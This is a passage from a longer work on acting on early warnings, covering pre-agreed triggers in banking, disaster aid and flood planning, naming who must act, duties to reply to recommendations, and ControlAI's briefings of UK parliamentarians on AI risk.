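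Voters appear to have rewarded prevention at least once during the COVID-19 pandemic. New Zealand's government locked down early, kept deaths very low, and won half of all votes in October 2020. Voters there could see on the evening news what had happened in other countries, a comparison people rarely have when a government prevents a disaster. The prime minister's popularity may also explain the result, and one election is too little evidence to tell. The government was also responding to an alarm rather than preparing in advance, so its win tells us little about whether anyone would have thanked the British government for finishing its flu plans in 2018.

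Electoral incentives therefore plausibly explain why ministers neglected preparedness, but they are a weak explanation for the failure to act in February 2020. By then the danger was weeks away, and a government that expected to face the voters afterwards had a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe.

### What the new rules require

To keep exercises from being forgotten, Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each one and, within six months, a plan that specifies which body will take each step. The UK held its next large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus.

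Governments agreed in June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but not for the United States, which rejected them and left the WHO in January 2026. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The head of the WHO can declare one when a communicable disease meets three conditions: it is spreading widely between and within countries, it is overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, and it requires a faster and better coordinated international response. A high risk is enough to meet either of the first two conditions, so the WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full.

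A declaration does create some duties. The WHO must help countries obtain vaccines and other health products, and countries undertake to help one another as far as their laws and resources allow. Each country must also have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. But the WHO's recommendations on how to contain a disease are only advice, so a health minister who does not act on them breaks no rule.

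There is a reasonable case for keeping the WHO's advice non-binding. A country may hesitate to report an outbreak if the report could trigger compulsory measures by every other country. The WHO can also be wrong about how dangerous a new virus is, and it does not answer to the voters who would bear the costs. Neither is a reason to let governments ignore the advice without explaining why.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, states even more explicitly that nothing in it lets the WHO order a country to close its borders, require vaccinations or impose a lockdown. Its most concrete promise concerns manufacturers that join a planned scheme for sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. They would sign contracts with the WHO obliging them, in a pandemic emergency, to make available a target of 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines,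 medicines and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

Countries cannot sign the Agreement until they adopt an annex detailing that scheme, and the Agreement enters into force only after 60 of them ratify it. The earliest planned date for adopting the annex was May 2026, so 60 countries would have had to ratify the Agreement within about six months for it to bind anyone by the end of that year. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force.

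## Triggers agreed in advance

The World Health Organization's alarm of January 2020 left each government to decide for itself what to do. A trigger settles that question beforehand.

### The parts of a trigger

In the salt case, the latest start date comes when the wells reach 64% of the danger level. Suppose the region agrees that once the average reading reaches 60%, the water company must sign the pipeline contract within 90 days, using a loan the finance ministry has already approved. This trigger has an indicator (the average reading), a level (60%), an action (signing the contract), a responsible party (the water company) and money (the loan). In other cases the company might need legal authority instead of money.

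The agreement also sets its trigger level low enough to leave time for construction. At three points a year, the wells will reach 60% in six years and eight months. That leaves just over 13 years to build a pipeline that takes 12. If the level were 90%, the company could follow the agreement and still finish the pipeline nearly nine years late. If nobody had approved the loan in advance, the company would have to ask for it at 60%, and the finance official could then ask for readings from a second set of wells.

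AI companies' if-then commitments have a similar form, but the longest record of a trigger in use comes from American banking.

### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s and early 1990s, more than a thousand American savings institutions failed, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital and obliges regulators to do more as capital falls. These were the main levels in 2011:

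| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions under the rule |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
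| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank that misses any one of the ratios falls into a lower category. Each bank's main federal regulator already has the power to act without a new law or a vote in Congress.

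The rule had its first serious test in the 2008 crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into those categories.

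The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance.

Capital was a late indicator because a bank's loans usually go bad some time before it has to record the losses. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less in the lowest capital categories. Regulators often knew about the trouble long before capital fell. More than 80% of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days.

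These figures probably understate what the rule achieved. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the trigger levels, and the 569 exclude banks that survived for that reason. The officials who wind up failed banks also said that the 90-day deadline gave them time to find buyers and brought higher bids. The rule seems to have been more useful for closing banks than for saving them.

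### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023. Three months earlier, its holding company's best-quality capital was 12% of risk-weighted assets, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, also counted as well capitalised.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It intended to keep many of them until they matured, so it did not have to subtract the losses on those bonds from its capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) puts these losses at over $15 billion at the end of 2022, or 89% of the bank's best-quality capital. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion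 the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank the day after that, much too soon for a 90-day deadline to help.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve, its main federal regulator. In November 2021, supervisors told the bank that its preparations for large withdrawals fell short. They considered lowering its management rating that autumn but decided they did not yet have enough support, partly because their predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. In May 2022, they gave the bank seven more months to deal with one of the matters they had classed as "requiring immediate attention".

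Supervisors finally downgraded the bank that summer and began drafting an informal enforcement action. Although they had the power to act, they held the draft open in case further examinations turned up something to add, and it was still a draft when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes this style of supervision as "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence.

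A trigger based on something other than capital might have led to earlier action. GAO is confident that such triggers would, but its main examples are two banks already known to have failed. In 2022 the FDIC was reporting high unrealised losses on securities across the industry, so a trigger based on those losses could have flagged many banks that survived.

### Somalia and Bangladesh

Famine analysts began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010. By March 2011 they were warning of famine in some areas if the next rains failed, and the rains did fail. Large-scale funding came only after the United Nations declared a famine in two southern regions on 20 July 2011. A later study estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, around half of them children under five.

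Analysts can declare a famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. Large numbers of people are already dying by then, so donors who waited for a declaration were too late to prevent a catastrophe. A declaration also doesn't oblige any donor to pay.

Aid agencies faced other obstacles besides late money. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had banned many agencies, and American counter-terrorism law made agencies afraid to work there. A trigger that released funds would not have removed those obstacles. Donors responded much sooner to warnings in 2017, probably in part because they remembered 2011, and Somalia avoided a famine that year. An automatic trigger is therefore not the only way to get an early response.

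In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations tried agreeing on its response to flooding in advance. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme, which used two triggers to get cash to families along the Jamuna River. The first trigger, a forecast ten days ahead that the river was more likely than not to exceed a flow expected about once in five years, started preparations such as phoning families to check their details. The second, a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, released the cash, which the UN's emergency fund had already set aside.

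The forecasts activated the first trigger on 4 July and the second on 11 July. On 14 July the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began sending 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each by phone, about two weeks' food spending. The river was due to peak on 17 July. After the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Families who got the money were 62% less likely to report later that they had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved relatives and livestock to safety, and they lost fewer assets. Three months afterwards, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and the adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. When Pople and colleagues compared households within the same village, they found no reliable difference in how much adults ate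 or how much families borrowed.

The study was not randomised. Its comparison families were on the same aid lists but had no working account with the one mobile-payment company that WFP used. They looked similar to the recipients in the few respects the researchers could check, but may have differed in income or wealth. They also received no cash from the scheme, so the main results show that money before a flood helps, but are weaker evidence that it helps more than the same money afterwards. The scheme clearly paid out quickly, largely because questions about who would pay whom had been settled before the river rose.

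In conflict prevention, by contrast, the NYU Center on International Cooperation lists unclear triggers and ambiguous mandates among the reasons early action is slow. It also notes that donors typically want more data and certainty before acting.

### Choosing a level from the lead time

A cash transfer takes days to arrange, but a flood barrier can take decades. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, deals with tidal flooding in and around London. Its planners did not know how fast the sea would rise, so they considered anything from less than a metre by 2100 to an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case immediately could waste billions of pounds, while waiting to see how fast the sea rose could leave too little time to build.

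They used a method now called adaptive pathways, which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in a general form in 2013. Planners list the possible measures, such as higher river walls, changes to the existing Thames Barrier and a new barrier further downstream. They estimate how much sea-level rise each can cope with and which later measures it would rule out. The result is a map of routes, with points at which people must choose the next one. Each of these points has to come before the current defences reach their limit:

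decision level = limit of current defences − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose the defences can withstand a rise of 100 cm and take 30 years to replace. If the sea rises by 6 mm a year, the decision to replace them must be made by the time it has risen 82 cm. At 15 mm a year, the decision must be made by 55 cm. The planners therefore have to monitor the rate as well as the level, because a government that fixed its trigger at 82 cm and never revised it could finish the new defences far too late.

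The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes, and reviews the whole plan about every ten years. In its 2023 update, it moved the date for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also called for a decision by 2040 on what should replace the current arrangement, so that the replacement can be ready by 2070. Meanwhile, it can cheaply keep options open by protecting land that a new barrier might need.

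The plan is a good model for choosing a level, but it doesn't fund a new barrier. No government has yet faced the expensive decision, so it isn't known whether ministers will make it on time.

### Objections to triggers

One objection is that the indicator may react too late, as bank capital did. GAO tested some earlier signals, such as the share of bad loans, and combined them in a model. Some banks later failed without triggering the capital rule. In early 2008, the model gave these banks an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. That difference is a useful warning, but if a 20% estimate is accurate, four out of five banks with that score will survive the year, so closing them all would be unreasonable.

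The best response is to tie minor actions to early, uncertain signals and major ones to later, clearer signals. In Bangladesh, a false alarm at the first stage would have led only to some unnecessary phone calls. A regulator could similarly respond to a 20% risk with an inspection or a temporary limit on growth.

FDIC officials also worry that the signals that mattered in the last crisis may not matter in the next. A trigger can avoid this by measuring how long a known problem has gone unsolved. Some of the FDIC's recommendations to Signature Bank about its cash planning stayed open from 2018 until the bank failed. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action when a serious concern is still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. According to GAO, that rule would have applied to Signature as early as 2019. The rule still allowed examiners to consider stronger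 action and then do nothing, and the FDIC said it planned to make escalation the expected course.

The Federal Reserve's procedures required examiners to weigh the number of open concerns but did not specify how many were too many. Its officials defended this as leaving room for judgement, but with a fixed minimum response, examiners could still use their judgement about doing more. In 2011, GAO asked regulators to consider triggers not based on capital. GAO records that Congress had not acted on the idea by February 2026, and that in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its rules on when to escalate.

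People can also game an indicator. When Silicon Valley Bank's internal measures showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions behind them, which lowered the measured risk but left much of the real risk in place. Gaming is less likely when those who stand to lose from the action don't control the measurement. In Bangladesh, for example, the families and aid agencies could not alter the river forecast.

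Several indicators are harder to game than one, but they produce more false alarms. If five independent indicators each give a false alarm in 5% of years, at least one will do so in about 23% of years. Requiring two at once cuts this to about 2%, but misses dangers that show up in only one. Indicators of the same danger usually move together, so the real figures would differ.

Officials may also override the rule when it is triggered. Over the weekend of the 2023 failures, the Treasury secretary approved an exception to a different banking rule, which requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank at the least cost to its fund. The exception let the FDIC protect all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit. Officials feared more bank runs, and they may well have been right. In 2011, some officials and an industry group had told GAO that large banks short of capital were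 more likely than small ones to get help or extra time. Officials are therefore most likely to override a rule when applying it would do the most immediate damage.

But rules can make an override difficult and visible. To keep a critically undercapitalised bank open beyond 90 days, its regulator and the FDIC must both agree and document why. The 2023 exception needed the backing of two boards and the Treasury secretary, and the law required notice to Congress and a review by GAO. Officials also told GAO that the capital rule helped state regulators close banks despite strong pressure to keep them open. The main problem with the trigger in the 2008 crisis was what it measured, not that officials ignored it. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by inspectors general, found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital had limited its effectiveness.

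An agreed level can later change. Until 2018, the Federal Reserve supervised banks more strictly once they had $50 billion in assets. After a change in the law, it raised the level to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $56 billion at the end of 2018, and by the Federal Reserve's own account, the change delayed stricter supervision of the bank by at least three years.

Some trigger levels turn out to be wrong, so it makes more sense to agree in advance who may change a level, when, and on what evidence than to freeze the levels for good. The capital levels did not change between 1992 and 2011, although 17 of the 29 specialists GAO surveyed thought raising them would make the rule more effective. The Thames planners move their dates when they learn more about the sea or the state of the walls. A government that raises a level because the action has become inconvenient should at least have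 to publish how much lead time remains at the new level.

Finally, a trigger may become an excuse for doing nothing below it, much as an action level for radon can reassure people whose reading is lower. Something like this happened at Silicon Valley Bank. As the bank approached $100 billion, supervisors held back partly because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. Their hours on the bank had fallen between 2017 and 2019 while it grew. Once it passed $100 billion, they had to assemble a new team, and the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that they handled the changeover badly.

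The capital rule is less clear evidence for this objection. Regulators were slow to act on troubled banks above its levels, but GAO had found much the same reluctance in early 1991, before the rule existed, so the rule failed to end the habit of waiting but did not create it. Several smaller steps leave less room for waiting than a single large step. The inspector general recommended bringing in large-bank supervisors before a growing bank reaches the threshold, for example through joint reviews. In the salt case, the region could start the surveys and permits at 45% and sign the contract at 60%, so that the water company would have work to do long before the main trigger.

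## Naming who must act and requiring an answer

The water agency cannot force the region to agree on a trigger, but it can decide whom to address in its briefing and what to ask of them. In the stairwell that smelled of gas, Chloe was sure of the danger but did not feel that calling was her job in particular, though somebody could have made it her job by asking her to call.

### Asking one person

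In the summer of 1972, Thomas Moriarty's team staged thefts on Jones Beach in New York. One researcher left a radio on a blanket and walked away, and another took it. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), 95% of people nearby intervened if the first researcher had asked them to keep an eye on the things, compared with about one in five if the researcher had not spoken to them. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) reports a similar pattern when the team staged suitcase thefts in New York cafeterias. On the beach, people who had agreed to watch the radio were also more likely to notice the theft.

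The people in Moriarty's study had agreed to the request face to face a few minutes earlier, whereas a finance minister named in a report has promised nothing. Moriarty's results may be due as much to the promise as to the request. A pretest in a later study, *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, suggested that bystanders would not intervene at all without a prior verbal commitment.

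Naming someone can help even without a promise. *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) describes Patrick Markey's 2000 study of 400 internet chat rooms, each with 2 to 19 other people present. In each room, an assistant asked how to look up a user's profile. When the assistant asked the whole room, help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms. When the assistant asked one person by name, the number of people present made almost no difference. The study was not a randomised experiment, and fuller rooms may have been slower for other reasons, such as more messages scrolling past.

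In a randomised experiment, Blair and colleagues emailed 400 graduate students in the name of a student who could not find the university library's website. Each message appeared to have gone to the recipient alone or also to 1, 14 or 49 others. Of the students who saw at most one other recipient, 36% replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 14 or 49 others. There was no reliable difference between the two larger groups.

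Even so, the student would be more likely to get a reply by sending one email to 15 people than by writing to only one person. If each of the 15 replies with a probability of 14%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one reply is about 90%. Sending 15 separate emails would raise that chance to over 99% if each recipient were as likely to reply as someone emailed alone. An agency that needs a volunteer and can accept anyone should therefore ask many people separately, but if it needs a particular office's signature, it has to ask that office.

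Naming people may also work for reasons unrelated to diffusion of responsibility. In *Group size and personalization's effect on Facebook message response rates* (Fatkin and Lansdown, 2017), 176 people sent a survey to one, three, six or nine friends. Greeting friends by name brought more replies, but the results did not support diffusion of responsibility. People may respond better to a message that looks written for them.

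### Giving them something they can do

The person also has to be able to do what the message asks. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains why, using a theory called the extended parallel process model. People first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they pay no further attention. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

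People who believe they can cope try to control the danger, for example by using sunscreen, while those who doubt it try to control their fear, for example by refusing to think about skin cancer or getting angry at the warning. People switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear at a "critical point", where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the response. Beyond that point, in the model, a more frightening message makes action less likely unless it also raises confidence.

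Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Similarly, a mayor who hears that the wells are failing, and knows that the town could never afford a pipeline, may prefer to talk about something else, which would look the same as deferral in the minutes.

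The evidence supports a milder version of the theory. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages produced the most defensive reactions when they gave people little reason to think the recommended response would work. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok found that a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. But only six studies met their requirements, which included varying threat and efficacy independently and measuring behaviour.

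A much larger analysis suggests that leaving out the solution weakens a warning rather than making it backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Messages worked better if they assured people that they could act or that acting would help, but messages without such assurance did not make things worse on average.

Warnings also seem to have more effect when they state that the recommended response works. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations for messages that said this and 0.18 for messages that did not mention it. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random person who received the warning would score higher than a random person who did not about 60% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. Telling people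 that they were capable of the response made no reliable difference.

These findings are mostly about health messages, which made up 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons. On environmental topics, the average effect was close to zero (0.06). Many studies also measured intentions rather than behavior. Only one of the 54 studies in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured whether people got vaccinated, and the frightening message made no difference. Officials also face a different problem, because a minister may know that a pipeline would work but lack the money or the votes for it.

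### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose that the pipeline's surveys and permits, which take up the first five of its twelve years, cost $5 million. The agency could write the main sentence of its briefing in any of these ways:

1. Salt in the wells has risen from 25% to 40% of the danger level in five years.
2. At its present rate, salt in the wells will reach the danger level in twenty years, so work on a twelve-year pipeline must start within eight.
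3. At its present rate, salt in the wells will reach the danger level in twenty years, so we ask the finance ministry to decide by 30 June whether to pay $5 million for surveys and permits for a twelve-year pipeline.

The first version leaves the audience to work out the latest start date. The second states it, but a mayor with three years left in office may conclude that the next mayor will have to deal with the problem. The third gives a date within the current budget year and includes a yes-or-no question for the ministry.

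Naming who must act also gives the agency more ways to be wrong. The finance ministry might reply that it cannot release money until the water company applies for it. That would embarrass the agency, but it would be useful because everyone would then know who has to move first. The other people at the meeting may also relax once they hear that the ministry has the job, much as hearing about the flu board reassured Matt Hancock.

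We do not know whether officials would respond differently to the three versions, and some of the evidence is discouraging. In 2007 the Bank for International Settlements named both the audience and the action when it told central banks to tighten monetary policy. After Exercise Cygnus, NHS England was named to lead planning for a surge of patients, and the planning was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Neither the central banks nor NHS England had to answer by a fixed date.

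### The duty to reply

A duty to reply requires the addressee of a warning to act or to explain publicly, by a deadline, why not. One of the clearest examples covers recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. The secretary of transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) allows only 30 days for urgent recommendations.

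PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations* (2026) explains that the secretary can adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary must give a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. The department must also report on recommendations that are still open or that it refused in the previous year, and explain any missed deadlines. The NTSB grades the replies, and the grades include "Open Unacceptable Response", according to *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials.

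The aviation journalist Dan Pimentel reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, has stated in a fact sheet that it and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time. The NTSB has long reported a similar figure for all its recommendations, including those to companies and states that have no such duty, so the duty may add little. But recommendations to a federal agency often require a new regulation, which is harder than changing a company's procedures, so the duty could have a real effect even if the rates are similar.

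Agreement can also take decades to lead to action. In 1970, the NTSB called for technology that automatically stops trains. Congress didn't require it until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

Congress itself does not have to reply. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Congress to end a standoff and enact all 50 recommendations from the January 2025 midair collision near Washington. The NTSB wants aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of others nearby, and one disagreement is over where to require it. According to an NTSB comparison of two bills, one would require it in every class of airspace the NTSB listed, while the other, in the version the NTSB analysed, would not require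 it in any of them.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU set up after the 2008 financial crisis, can send a government or regulator either a warning or a recommendation. Only a recommendation requires the recipient to "act or explain", which means reporting what it has done or justifying doing nothing. The ESRB grades the answer. If it finds the answer inadequate, it can inform the EU's Council but cannot impose a fine.

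The ESRB warned Germany about its housing market in 2019 and sent it a recommendation in December 2021. The following month, the German regulator announced higher capital requirements for banks, including an extra layer for home loans. The timing fits the idea that a recommendation gets more done than a warning, but house prices had kept rising since the warning, and the regulator might have acted anyway. The ESRB had also asked Germany to create legal powers to limit mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes. That required legislation, and progress was much slower.

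In another case, the ESRB recommended in 2011 that every EU country make one authority responsible for the stability of its whole financial system by the middle of 2013. Under the duty to answer, Italy gave explanations for a decade before creating a committee for the purpose by a decree of December 2023.

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 goes further by combining a duty to reply with duties to act. The government must set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level, and ministers who choose a different one must publish their reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

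Ministers accepted the committee's recommended level for each of the first six periods, and the country met the first three limits. By 2024, emissions were about half their 1990 level. Not all of this fall was due to the Act, since the 2008 recession also cut emissions, and European rules and a carbon price helped push coal out of power stations. Ministers have found it easier to accept limits than to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts required to meet the UK's 2030 target.

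### Paperwork

A duty to answer every warning may make civil servants better at writing replies without making them more likely to act. The UK government was able to write that all 22 recommendations from Cygnus had been "taken forward" while most remained incomplete, and a duty to reply could produce more statements like this. Replying also takes time from people who might otherwise do the recommended work. Advisers may respond by asking only for what they expect to get, which would raise their acceptance rate and make both them and the government look better.

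The record of the NTSB and the ESRB does not resolve this serious problem, but a written answer can give other people something to challenge. The High Court in London found the British government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, and the government had to produce a new plan each time. In the second case, ministers had assumed that all their policies would succeed, without enough information about the risk that they would not. Campaign groups could bring these cases because the Climate Change Act required ministers to have plans and publish them, though the groups also needed lawyers and money.

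An answer can also let people contest a deferral. A 90-day rule would have required ministers to state publicly in 2017 which Cygnus lessons they would carry out and by when, and which they would not. They might still have moved the staff to Brexit planning, but Parliament and the local authorities responsible for social care would have known about that decision two years before the pandemic.

If "we are considering this carefully" counts as an answer, the duty to respond will probably just produce paperwork. The American rule is better because it requires a timetable or a refusal, and because someone other than whoever wrote the reply grades it. The rule could sensibly also require an official who wants more evidence to specify which result would settle the matter and when it will arrive. The duty should cover only a few important warnings, since an office that must answer hundreds of findings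 will give most of them a standard paragraph.

### When each share is small

Those told to act may accept that the danger is real but reply that their own contribution makes no difference. The Dutch government tried this argument against Urgenda, an environmental foundation that had sued it for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. It argued that the Netherlands produces roughly half a percent of the world's emissions, so Dutch cuts alone would barely affect the climate.

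In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that its share of global emissions was too small to matter. It upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court based this duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It reasoned that every tonne emitted uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, so no reduction is negligible, and that each country is responsible for its own part. Otherwise, it added, any country could escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries' emissions.

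The court did not dispute that Dutch cuts would have a small effect on their own, but it argued that holding each country to account gives the best chance that all will contribute. This answers the moral argument well but addresses free-riding only partly, because a Dutch court cannot order China or the United States to cut emissions.

The 25% figure is more open to criticism. It came from a range of 25% to 40% that the IPCC had given for developed countries as a group, and the science did not determine how much each country should cut. But the Dutch government had aimed for 30% until 2011. The court found that the government had not properly explained why a smaller cut would now be acceptable, and treated this almost as a failure to answer. It left the choice of measures to the government and parliament.

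The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, years earlier than planned, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level. A mild winter and the pandemic also reduced emissions, and without them the country might have missed the target.

The International Court of Justice considered the same problem among states in July 2025, in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court held unanimously that states have a legal duty to use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the effort required depends partly on a state's means. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody can attribute climate damage to a particular state when all of them emit. It said that scientists can estimate each state's contribution, and that an injured state may hold one emitter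 responsible even if others share the blame.

This rejects in law the outcome André Nollkaemper feared in practice, that no one would bear a responsibility shared by many. An injured state would still have to prove a sufficiently direct link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own losses, which could be very difficult. The opinion is also not binding. It gives lawyers and national courts a strong argument, but no government has a deadline for answering it.

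### The year 2000

The response to the year-2000 computer problem did not require a ruling about shares. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they could mistake the year for 1900. Banks might have miscalculated interest, and pension offices might have treated people as not yet born. Programmers had warned about this since at least the 1970s, but their employers did little for most of that time.

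Much of the Y2K repair work took place in the last few years before the deadline. In the United States, companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on it, including about $8.5 billion from the federal government. The date was certain, so nobody could hope for more time. A bank also could not rely on another bank's repairs to fix its own programs, and it would lose customers if its systems failed. The securities regulator told listed companies to disclose how ready they were.

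In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Clinton to put somebody in charge of the Year 2000 computer problem. Clinton did so in February 1998, less than two years before the date change, by creating a council under John Koskinen, a former senior budget official. Federal agencies had to repair their critical systems by March 1999, and about 92% of those systems were ready by then. Meanwhile, Congressman Stephen Horn published letter grades for each agency, many of them bad. Nearly all the critical systems were ready by December.

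Little went wrong on the day, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been small. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money had been wasted, since countries and small firms that had done far less also had few problems. But those countries may have relied less on old custom software, and they benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Some of the faults were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because it got their ages wrong.

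The case is therefore better evidence that people can act on a warning in time than that their work prevented a catastrophe. It is also hard to separate the effects of the date, the owners' losses and the coordinator. The owners' losses probably mattered most in business, since many companies had started work before Koskinen's appointment and he could not give them orders. The coordinator and the published grades probably mattered more for federal agencies, which do not lose customers. The mayors in the salt case are in a harder position than the banks, because a town that pays for a quarter of the pipeline gets no water unless others pay for the rest.

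## What briefings on AI risk have led to

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, staff at the non-profit ControlAI briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians on the danger that AI could cause human extinction, and directly asked them to sign a public statement. One in three did, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), written by the policy adviser who gave the briefings.

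### Forty-five minutes and a statement to sign

Just over a third of these politicians were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Each briefing took 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. Most of the politicians knew AI only from occasionally using a chatbot, so García Martínez began with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. García Martínez let them read the list of signatories before explaining how companies build AI systems.

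ControlAI's statement repeats that 2023 warning. It adds that superintelligent AI, which ControlAI defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. When ControlAI first showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They may have been wrong partly because the sentence with that word only reports what other people have said, so a cautious politician can sign it without predicting extinction.

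García Martínez counts signatures because politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Signatures are a better measure than thanks, but there is no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of these politicians would have signed after a short email, and a few did sign without a meeting. Politicians who agree to discuss the dangers of AI may also be more willing to sign than their colleagues. The Brazilian mayors who heard about tax letters also got a 45-minute session, but researchers chose at random which mayors to invite and later checked what each municipality had done.

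A signature is also a small step. A backbencher who signs asks the government to act without naming a minister or a date, so they can still leave the matter to someone else. One parliamentarian saw the problem halfway through a briefing and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since raised possible next steps earlier in the conversation. Another parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!"

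The briefings only partly test whether showing people a trend heading for a threshold encourages them to wait, because the briefings relied mainly on the authority of experts rather than on a chart with a danger level.

### From signatures to a bill

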